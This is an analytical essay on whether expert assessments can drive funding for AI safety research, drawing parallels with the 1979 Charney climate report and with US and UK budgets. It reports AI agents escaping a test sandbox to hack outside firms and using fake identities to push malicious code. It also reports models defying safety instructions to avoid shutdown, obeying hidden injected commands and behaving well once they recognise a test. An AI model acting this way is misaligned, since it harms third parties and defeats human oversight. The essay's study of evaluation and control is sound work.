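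The main research agenda came out of a conference in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, explains that the first meeting, in 2025, was meant to identify research that experts broadly considered valuable. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the second meeting, in May 2026, which produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with Casper and Mindermann (2026) as lead writers. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and officials from Britain, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea. No listed contributor represented a US government agency.

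Despite its name, the Singapore document is closer to a research plan than to a consensus statement. Its organisers wanted to encourage public and private investment in safety research. They grouped the priorities under seven policy areas, from cyber attacks to loss of control, but did not rank the areas or give them costs or dates.

| Document | Who asked for it | Question | Number and range | Support offered | How it treats dissent | Research requested |
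|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charney's panel, 1979 | White House science office | How much would doubled carbon dioxide warm the Earth? | 3°C, from 1.5 to 4.5°C | Heating of 4 watts per square metre, feedbacks and climate models | Explains why two groups' models disagreed | None |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Its organisers | None; it asserts a priority | None | None | Sceptics can decline to sign | None |
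| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Might the world need a way to slow automated AI research? | None | AI could speed up AI research | Signatories add personal comments | Tools for slowing development |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The research group itself | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | Half gave 5% or more | Each respondent's judgement | The spread of answers | Not its purpose |
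| United Nations panel, 2026 | UN General Assembly | What does the evidence show about AI's benefits and risks? | None for catastrophe | Capability measures, tests and incidents | Members need not endorse every point | A list of gaps in the evidence |
| Casper and Mindermann, 2026 | Singapore | Which safety research matters most? | None for the overall risk | Recent incidents and test results | Revision until broad agreement remained | Risk assessment, safer development, control and resilience |

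Only the survey gives a number for the gravest harm, and because no shared calculation produced that 5%, a critic can only offer another number. A critic of the Charney report could accept the 4 watts, reject the treatment of clouds and work out a different answer.

### Looking for an equivalent of the four watts

An AI equivalent of Charney's 4 watts per square metre would need the same support from several independent methods, and it would have to be the first step from cause to effect.

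Capability trends are the best-measured candidate, and the United Nations panel reports two. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests into a single scale, rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that AI agents can complete. That time doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since. Agents would take about 15 months to progress from tasks of one working day to tasks of a working week at the older rate, and about 11 months at the newer one.

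The two groups built their measures differently, and both found that progress had sped up, which strengthens the finding. But models can memorise published answers, and they now score almost perfectly on many tests, so those tests can no longer be used to rank the strongest models. More importantly, the measures track only a suspected cause, as Keeling's record of rising carbon dioxide did, and not the harm it might do. They show what AI can do, but an agent that can work unaided for a week might use the time to cure a disease or to break into a bank.

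Cybersecurity has the most direct link between capability and effect. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. After it started using advanced models to find them, it fixed 423 in April 2026. The same ability helps attackers, so the overall effect depends on whether people find and install fixes before someone exploits the flaws. Charney's panel had a similar difficulty with clouds, but it could roughly estimate the size of their opposing effects. People still disagree about whether AI helps or harms cybersecurity overall.

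The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* offered a mechanism for faster progress, which is that AI could help to build better AI. This is a feedback, and a simple version of it works like the feedbacks in Charney's report. Suppose that each improvement speeds up research enough to bring a further improvement *f* times as large. The total is then:

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f)

If *f* is 0.5, the total is twice the original improvement, just as water vapour doubled Charney's 1°C of direct warming. If *f* is 0.9, the total is ten times the original improvement, and if *f* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something such as electricity or chips runs short. The signatories did not estimate *f* and wrote that it was hard to predict how much automation would accelerate progress.

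Researchers have detected the recent acceleration but have not, in the vocabulary of climate science, attributed it to a cause. The feedback may have begun, but the large cloud companies' capital spending also rose about fivefold, from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026, according to the United Nations panel. More chips would speed up progress even if *f* were zero. Casper and Mindermann's agenda includes better measures of how far AI has automated AI research, which could help with attribution.

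An AI panel could avoid this problem by making its question conditional, as Charney did, and asking only what would follow from a given level of capability. Economists have already made forecasts this way. Their median forecast for 2030 is that total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, will grow by 1.2% a year, or by between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI advances rapidly.

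Making the question conditional removed little of the disagreement. According to the panel, most of it was between economists who considered the same scenario but disagreed about how labour markets would absorb AI. Charney's condition left mostly physics to work out, whereas a panel that specifies the AI technology must still predict how society will respond.

Failures in tests are more direct evidence of danger than capability scores, because they show how a system can go wrong. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. In up to 84% of attempts, widely used coding agents obeyed commands that attackers had hidden in documents or code. However, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation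 Case-Study*).

These results are about different failures, so averaging them would be meaningless. They also depend heavily on the instructions, the tools and how the model interprets its situation. Nobody has found a failure rate for AI that is as stable as carbon dioxide's absorption of infrared radiation, which is the same in any competent laboratory.

Expert probabilities can cover what nobody has measured, and people who work with AI systems may notice warning signs before they can prove them. But the 2,778 answers were not all reached independently, since many respondents have read the same arguments. The climate reports had a milder form of this problem because they relied on shared models, but readers could inspect those models. AI experts also have a mixed record as forecasters. Several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, significantly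 earlier than many experts had expected. That is a reason to distrust confident reassurances that progress will be slow, though it is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

So an assessor can defend the claim that serious harm from AI is plausible and explain how it might happen, but nobody can yet estimate its likelihood or scale with a meaningful error range.

### Failures that people have already seen

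In one respect AI experts have better evidence than Charney's panel, which could not point to any human-caused warming. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

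About a week later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, also had an incident during routine testing. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve it. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Cyber Daily, the institute had not anticipated deceptive behaviour this severe.

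The testers had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, and the institute told Cyber Daily that this pushed the models towards more creative and more transgressive methods. The testers had also assumed that they did not need to tell the models to avoid deceiving people. A sceptic can fairly call this a badly designed test, but badly specified tasks are common in ordinary work, and a careful employer would not want a system that attacks strangers when it cannot finish a job.

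Attribution is much easier here than it was for the climate, because testers can rerun a scenario like this one with a single condition changed, while climate scientists could not rerun the twentieth century without coal. Other harms are visible too. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, and chatbots have played a part in several deaths, according to the United Nations panel.

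Some harm from AI has therefore been seen, but not the extinction or permanent loss of control that the 2023 signatories warned about. The incidents show that agents sometimes escape supervision, but the institute and OpenAI both found out and intervened. A few such cases cannot show how likely people are to lose control for good, just as a hot summer could not show how much the Earth would eventually warm.

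Some of the harm from AI may also be latent, as the warming was in 1979. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall the copies. Casper and Mindermann estimate that such open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that a closed model has today will probably appear in open-weight models within a year, often with safeguards that users can remove. Casper and Mindermann expect the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models to spread this way.

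This is the closest AI parallel to the ocean's delay of warming, and people can measure it. It is much shorter than the "several decades" described by Charney's panel, and shorter than the 18 months American agencies need to prepare a budget. The estimate is rough because the gap differs between abilities and is measured with the same imperfect tests. The spread of an ability also doesn't determine the amount of damage, because defenders get the models too.

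The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. Ocean measurements independently supported Verner Suomi's similar warning in 1979. The UN panel's warning rests mainly on the observation that AI develops faster than people can study it, which is persuasive, but governments can't tell from it how long they have.

### Agreement on studying the risk, not on its size

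Researchers from rival companies and rival countries agreed on the Singapore priorities, and the economists also asked for research. The agreement is genuine, but people who attend an AI safety conference probably already think the subject is worth studying.

Sceptics about extinction can support research too. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI wrote that he favoured reducing any risk and was willing to work on it himself. He objected that the 2023 signatories had not explained how extinction would happen. A general worry about powerful technology is not enough to show that the whole human species could die out. Without a proposed mechanism, other scientists cannot check it for weak steps, and officials cannot tell which precaution would help.

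Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions, many of which he thought took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Asking for the probability of extinction treats it as a serious possibility from the start, and people who reject that premise may drop out, leaving a sample that overstates the concern. His objection to using the survey to measure the risk could be right even if the risk is high.

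In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao writes that he fears AI will reach a point at which it can build better AI, like a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and that he sees no company or country willing to stop alone. His colleague Micah Carroll adds that new models arrive every few weeks and that their failures would have worse consequences, so safeguards may not keep up and the margin for error shrinks. Neither argument requires an AI that hates people. Together they describe competing companies that are increasing AI's power faster than their own ability to correct mistakes.

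The 2026 signatories partly answered the complaint about mechanism by explaining much more than those of 2023 had. But they did not explain how a loss of control would lead to extinction, or show that the feedback is strong enough for a runaway, which is the step the case depends on most.

The signatories' agreement deserves more weight because they have seen models that outsiders have not, and because they were asking for tools that could slow their own employers down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But employees may overrate the importance of what they are building, and a large company may find it easier to comply with new rules than a small rival would.

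Estimates vary widely even among people who take the danger seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter in September 2026. He considered current models low-risk. Half of AI Impacts' respondents had given a figure of about 5% or less, with no time limit. An estimate of 0.1% would be less than a hundredth of Hubinger's, whereas the top of Charney's range was three times the bottom.

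Premise 2 therefore fails for AI in the form that held for climate. By 1983 American climate experts mostly argued about which half of an agreed range to favour. AI experts have no agreed range, and some doubt that the question has a useful answer. Their agreement is closer to the one those climate experts reached on research while disagreeing about the danger.

Evidence should bear on one part of the dispute, whether failures of control become rarer or more common as models improve. But the United Nations panel says leading models are getting better at recognising tests. If newer models failed less often, they might really have improved, or they might have behaved well because they recognised the test.

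### Whether money could answer one of the questions

Casper and Mindermann call for research to prioritize evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. This is good support for premise 3, that the agreement can be turned into questions that funded research could answer.

If a model behaves well in 300 independent test runs, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 1% of such runs. That bound holds for ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there. Suppose instead that it recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Then only about 30 of the 300 runs show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the bound on its failure rate in those cases rises to about 10%. If nobody knows how often it recognises a test, 300 clean runs are very weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary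 use.

The UK AI Security Institute admits a related weakness in its sabotage study. Its method might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when it is confident of success. The researchers want to search more actively for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic, and to measure better whether models detect that they are being tested. Money could pay for both, since realistic scenarios take skilled people a long time to build and thousands of runs use a lot of computing power.

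A funder would also need to know whether the new methods worked. To test them, researchers could train 100 models, giving half a hidden habit of sabotage that appears only in tasks the model classifies as real. Evaluators would then try to identify the models with the habit without being told which they were. Someone who guessed would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a team that sorted 90 correctly would clearly have a useful method, while a score of 52 would be close to chance. A planted habit might be easier to find than one that arose by itself in training, so researchers could also compare the test results with records of how the same models later behaved in use.

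The evaluation question compares reasonably well with the question about clouds that headed the American global change programme. Both concern a specific gap and can be divided into feasible measurements. The evaluation question has a clearer test of success, because the Committee on Earth Sciences never said how much better its cloud models had to become.

The AI question is harder in other ways. An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a cloud does not change because a satellite is observing it. The clouds of 1990 were still worth studying in 2000, but developers replace their leading models every few months, so a three-year project on today's models could deliver a precise answer about systems that hardly anyone still uses. Money would therefore be better spent on methods that carry over to new models, with fresh planted tests for each generation, than on a definitive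 assessment of any one model.

Research alone cannot address some items on the Singapore agenda. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that companies lack sufficient incentives to use them. For child sexual abuse material, they consider the science comparatively mature and the main obstacle to be a lack of common standards and adoption.

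Even for the evaluation question, a grant alone would not be enough. The researchers would also need the most advanced models, including those not yet public, and records of how people use them. The companies hold both, and the United Nations panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

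## Whether a government would fund AI safety research on the strength of an expert report

Britain and the United States already fund AI safety research, but an expert assessment does not seem to have prompted the latest increase in either country. British ministers announced more money after AI agents escaped from tests, and American officials justified theirs mainly by citing competition with other countries.

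Premise 4, that a budget institution turns research questions into appropriations, looks more promising for AI now than it did for climate in 1979. The US government already has an interagency committee and a budget crosscut for AI research. But the crosscut has no line for safety, so it doesn't show how much the government spends on safety research.

### What the two governments pay for

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models for the government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards for industry. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asks Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations.

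The rest of NIST did much worse. The President proposed cutting the agency's budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. Two-thirds of that cut would come from ending one-off projects that Congress had added, but quantum research would also lose 32% and biotechnology 35%. AI was the only part of the agency for which he requested a programme increase.

NIST wrote that the money would speed up AI innovation and promote America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", as the President's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had proposed. Safety was also part of the purpose, since NIST wanted to test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Its justification cites the Action Plan but no scientific assessment.

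The dates suggest that experts could have had some influence on this request. If agencies followed the usual schedule, they began work on it in spring 2025, a few months after the first International AI Safety Report. The request went to Congress in April 2026, three months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, so that summer's incidents cannot explain it. The only earlier cause NIST named was the political decision.

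Published budget figures for CAISI differ, even though it is a small office. Congress set aside $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, while IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, puts its operating budget at $15 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026) gives the 2027 request as $28 million. Gates and Szakal seem to have counted the whole $17.0 million rise in NIST's AI line as CAISI's, including $0.9 million for inflation.

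It is harder to tell how much of the National Science Foundation's AI funding goes to safety. The abbreviations for agency-wide investments at the front of its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) include AI, quantum information science and secure cyberspace, but not AI safety. The agency may well fund safety projects under its general AI heading.

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023 (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), more than a year before the first International AI Safety Report could have justified it. Expert warnings, such as the one-sentence statement of May 2023, may still have helped bring the institute about.

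In early 2025 UK ministers announced a "reset" of the institute under its present name and gave it a new team on criminal misuse and closer ties with national security agencies. The institute also runs a £5 million fund, with grants of up to £200,000, for research on problems such as misuse and failures in critical systems. The government justified the fund partly on the grounds that reducing the risks would increase public trust and help businesses adopt AI.

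Ministers promised the institute much more money in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million, without giving a time period. Ministers wanted Britain to remain a leader in understanding AI's capabilities and risks. They also argued that the country would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure could withstand AI-enabled threats.

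This time, security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came before the funding, which the Treasury announced about three months later. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that concern had grown after the incidents. The AI Security Institute's (2026) letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November came too late to explain the Budget, as did his call the next day for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

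The sequence of events in Britain resembles the one in the late 1980s, when the ozone hole and a drought came shortly before the new funding. This doesn't prove that the events in Britain caused the increase, since ministers may have planned one anyway. But the institute had run one of the tests that went wrong, which suggests a small research budget can help uncover the events that justify a larger one.

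### An AI crosscut with no line for safety

Congress has required an annual report on federal computing research since 1991. The latest is the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which covers 20 agencies and offices in the fiscal 2026 request. OMB and OSTP take part in the committee that prepares it. Climate researchers had no comparable arrangement until the late 1980s.

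The council divides AI research into work that is mainly about AI and the AI-relevant part of work that agencies list under other headings, such as robotics or large-scale data. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly about AI | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI-relevant work under other headings | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
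| **Total** | **3,911.3** | **4,191.3** | **2,822.8** |

The groups are similar to the focused and contributing classes of the global change programme. But in 1989 the Committee on Earth Sciences counted only focused work in its headline total, while the council's headline total of $2.8 billion includes both groups. The second group makes up 35% of the council's total, and the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, account for more than half of that group.

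The $2.8 billion is also a third less than the estimate for 2025. The council explains that agencies usually spend more than the request in high-priority fields, and Congress gave NSF far more than the President wanted. Actual spending in 2026 is therefore probably higher than $2.8 billion.

The council includes safety in one of its six areas of focus for AI research, the security and resilience of AI systems. This area covers making the systems easier to interpret, control and steer. The council gives no sum for any of the six areas, but it does publish a separate table for advanced wireless research that divides $173.6 million among the agencies. Officials could produce the same kind of table for AI safety if someone with authority asked them to.

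The crosscut can also come out too late to guide the budget. The President sent his fiscal 2026 request to Congress in May 2025, and the council published its supplement a year later, seven months into the fiscal year. The Committee on Earth Sciences had published its first crosscut with the budget, when Congress could still use it. An AI safety table published after the appropriations would be of little use to budget examiners.

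### How $11 million could become $139 million

If the council created an AI safety programme and adopted the old division between focused and contributing work, CAISI's model testing would count as focused. The rest of NIST's AI research would count as contributing, along with the $65.6 million of AI-relevant work that agencies list under cybersecurity and privacy. The programme's headline budget for the first year would be $11 million.

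The next year, Congress gives CAISI the $27 million that NIST requested. The council also decides that the two contributing groups are about safety and moves them into the focused class, as the Committee on Earth Sciences did with NASA's satellites. In the table, cybersecurity research stays at its fiscal 2026 level.

| | First year ($ million) | Second year ($ million) | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
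| CAISI | 11.0 | 27.0 | New money |
| Rest of NIST's AI research | Not counted | 46.0 | New label |
| AI-relevant cybersecurity research | Not counted | 65.6 | New label |
| **Headline** | **11.0** | **138.6** | |

The headline total has grown almost thirteenfold, but only $16 million of the $127.6 million increase is new money. If the council also moved NSF's AI research into it, for which the President requested $412.0 million in fiscal 2026, the total would pass $550 million with no additional funding.

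Officials could defend each of these changes, because it is hard to say which research counts as AI safety. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also improves the product. The council's plans for next-generation AI include making it "more efficient and robust", and a robust system could be safer, more profitable or both. Climate officials could classify a satellite that measured clouds more easily, because it did not contribute to global warming.

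For a table of AI safety spending to be useful, agencies would therefore need to apply a rule for classifying projects before they know the total. They could count a project as focused only if its stated aim is to find, measure or reduce a specified danger from AI. Whenever they change the rule, they could publish the old and new totals side by side.

The same care applies to larger promises. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the President's science adviser expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. If the total falls, the $5 billion has to come from other research or from work that agencies already do. The money is also for using AI in science, not for studying AI's dangers.

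### Who would play the parts of NASA and OMB

NASA helped the global change programme because it had a large project ready, owned the equipment and stood to gain from a bigger budget. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is too small to play that role. The fiscal 2026 request included $47.8 million for AI at NIST, which ranked ninth among the agencies and was about half the Department of Agriculture's amount. NIST might do better in the role of the US Geological Survey, whose director could chair the climate committee partly because his agency did not threaten the others.

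The Department of Energy is a more plausible candidate for the role NASA played in climate research. It would receive $744.7 million of the $1,429.8 million requested for high-capability computing infrastructure and applications, and running thousands of realistic AI tests takes a lot of computing power. A national testing facility could appeal to the department as the Earth Observing System appealed to NASA, though this is a guess based on the department's budget and incentives. Following NASA's example would also be risky, because its project brought the climate programme money but tied the programme to expensive equipment for decades.

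NASA controlled the most important equipment for global change research, but no agency does for AI safety research, because AI companies own the leading models. In Britain, for example, the Treasury promised the new AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The companies' contribution may be worth less than it appears, since a credit priced at £1 can cost the seller much less. Even so, the lab will depend partly on companies whose products it may have reason to criticise.

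OMB and OSTP could still play the roles they played in global change research. In their joint memorandum on research priorities for fiscal 2027, they told agencies that the aim was to make America the "unrivaled world leader" in emerging technologies, including AI (White House, 2025). An agency that wanted money for safety research would be wise to present the research as serving that aim, as NIST did. OSTP could ask for a safety table, but it could not pay for the research, because its whole budget is $8.0 million, unchanged since fiscal 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026).

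In Britain, the obvious equivalent of OMB is the Treasury, which can move faster. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the October package at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms together. The institute's £120 million is about a sixth of that, and much of the rest was for cyber defence, biosecurity and industrial policy, so a reader who saw only the headline could easily overestimate the spending on safety.

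### Why opponents of regulation might pay

People who oppose regulation can still support research, because testing alone doesn't restrict anyone. NIST's request came from an administration that wanted AI dominance and a smaller NIST. The request offered something to people worried about Chinese models, biological weapons or political bias, since the $5 million for evaluations would promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". This group is at least as mixed as the one that supported the Global Change Research Act.

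The obvious objection to government funding is that AI companies can pay for the research themselves. They already do safety research, they know their models best, and they have far more money than CAISI. Climate scientists did not face this objection in the same form, because they were studying the atmosphere rather than a company's product.

The objection is convincing for faults that a company can find and repair in its own product, but much weaker for checking the company's claims, comparing rival models or testing foreign ones. A company has little reason to publish results that embarrass it, and customers have little reason to trust its account of a competitor. Most of CAISI's planned increase is for this kind of independent testing, so private research weakens the case for public money but doesn't remove it.

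Access to the models is a more serious problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. They think its arrangement for testing models before release has been under threat. The additional £120 million can pay for more testers and computers, but it doesn't give the institute access to models that companies withhold.

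A legal right of access would solve much of this problem, but it would also be regulation. Politicians who support research because they dislike regulation might therefore vote for the money and against the right of access that would make it most useful. Disappointingly, Premise 5 implies that even if expert reports help to assemble a majority for research, that majority could depend on leaving out the powers researchers need.

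### What Congress could change

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it. The House science panel advanced the bill on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would protect the centre from an official closing it without asking Congress, but it would not by itself provide any money.

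The funding depends on fiscal 2027 appropriations. Gates and Szakal report that the House's draft gives NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, close to the President's $729.2 million. If the House wants to protect quantum research and still accept the increase for CAISI, it must cut something else within that total. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes an $81.1 billion bill for the same group of agencies.

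Congress funds NSF and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, through the same bill, so a joint request from them would go to one subcommittee in each chamber. This would help a modest safety programme. A programme that also included the Departments of Energy and War (the new name for Defense) would need agreement across several bills. The early global change programme had the same difficulty.

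In early December 2026, two months into the fiscal year, Congress had still not settled the amounts, so CAISI's increase remained a request. The temporary funding law was due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

### Research in place of rules

Premise 6 requires the research to serve its stated purpose, and critics can fairly worry that an AI research budget would serve a different one. The incidents of summer 2026 led to demands for regulation, but the October package mainly provided money. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while those demands grow louder. Its staff need the companies' cooperation, which gives them a reason to avoid a public fight over new laws. Ministers can point to the institute when asked what they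 are doing about AI.

Pielke and Sarewitz made this charge against climate research, and it needs the same kind of evidence here. The order of events does not show that ministers would have passed a law if they had had no institute to fund, because they might have done nothing.

The strongest reply is that some rules need tests that nobody has yet developed. Legislators could easily support Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control, but to enforce it they would have to specify what counts as losing control, in which tasks, and how often a model may fail. If the limit were one failure in 10,000 tasks, testers would need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a model met it. Even then, the model might have recognised that it was being tested, so the rule would not work without research on better tests.

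But this reply applies only to rules about how a model behaves. Governments don't need a scientific advance to require companies to report serious incidents, give testers access before release or protect model weights from theft. A politician who says mandatory incident reports must wait for more research is using the research as an excuse.

Legislators could reduce the danger that research delays action by copying the clause in the 1990 Act that bars the research programme from holding up other federal action. They could also define useful research more clearly than that Act does. NIST would measure CAISI's progress by the number of evaluation reports it publishes. With the increase, the target is 8 in 2027, rising to 12 a year from 2029; without it, the target is 4, rising to 5. An unread report would count as much as one that stopped a dangerous release. It would be better to count the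 serious faults that companies repaired after a test and those they left unrepaired.

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Britain's institute has already found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Developers can act on these findings within days, so AI testing may produce usable information sooner than climate research did. Companies still decide whether to use it, however.

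### Counting from January 2025

Charney's panel met in July 1979, and the Committee on Earth Sciences published the first global change budget in January 1989, nine and a half years later. The same interval, counted from the publication of the first International AI Safety Report in January 2025, would end in July 2034.

The equivalent of the January 1989 request would be a joint request from several agencies, with AI safety as its own heading and OMB's support. It would be wrong to treat CAISI's request or the British Budget as the end of the wait for funding. A single office with a growing budget resembles the Department of Energy's carbon dioxide programme of 1980, which later declined.

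The President could request money for AI safety research much sooner than 2034, the year the climate timetable would suggest. On the usual calendar, US agencies had sent OMB their fiscal 2028 requests by autumn 2026. OMB could still add a safety initiative, but the next full opportunity is fiscal 2029. Agencies would get guidance in spring 2027, the President would send the request to Congress in early 2028, and the money could arrive that October. The request would then come about three years after the first International AI Safety Report and more than six years earlier than on the climate timetable.

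The shorter schedule is plausible for two reasons. Officials spent much of the 1980s creating the committee, the crosscut and the research plans, and versions of all three now exist for AI. Failures also appear faster in AI than in the climate. Britain had an incident, a public argument and a promise of new money within about three months, while climate scientists waited years for anything as persuasive.

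Even the faster American schedule is slow for AI. If the length of tasks AI agents can complete kept doubling every 4.6 months, it would grow about 27-fold between December 2026 and October 2028. That extrapolation is unreliable, but a list of experiments written in spring 2027 would probably be out of date before the money arrived. Congress could help by funding ongoing testing of new models and letting the testers choose the experiments later.

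Automated research could then shorten the time from funding to results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work as safety researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If such agents also work on larger models, a funder could make more progress by buying computing time and rely less on hiring, which is slow. NIST plans 34 new positions with its increase but expects only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because of the time needed to fill them.

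The agents could measure whether each failure had become less common, which safety researchers often cannot do. They would be less useful against hidden sabotage or a gradual loss of control until someone developed a trustworthy test for them. A public funder would also need people or independent systems to check the agents' results, particularly if the agents came from a company whose models they were supposed to make safe.
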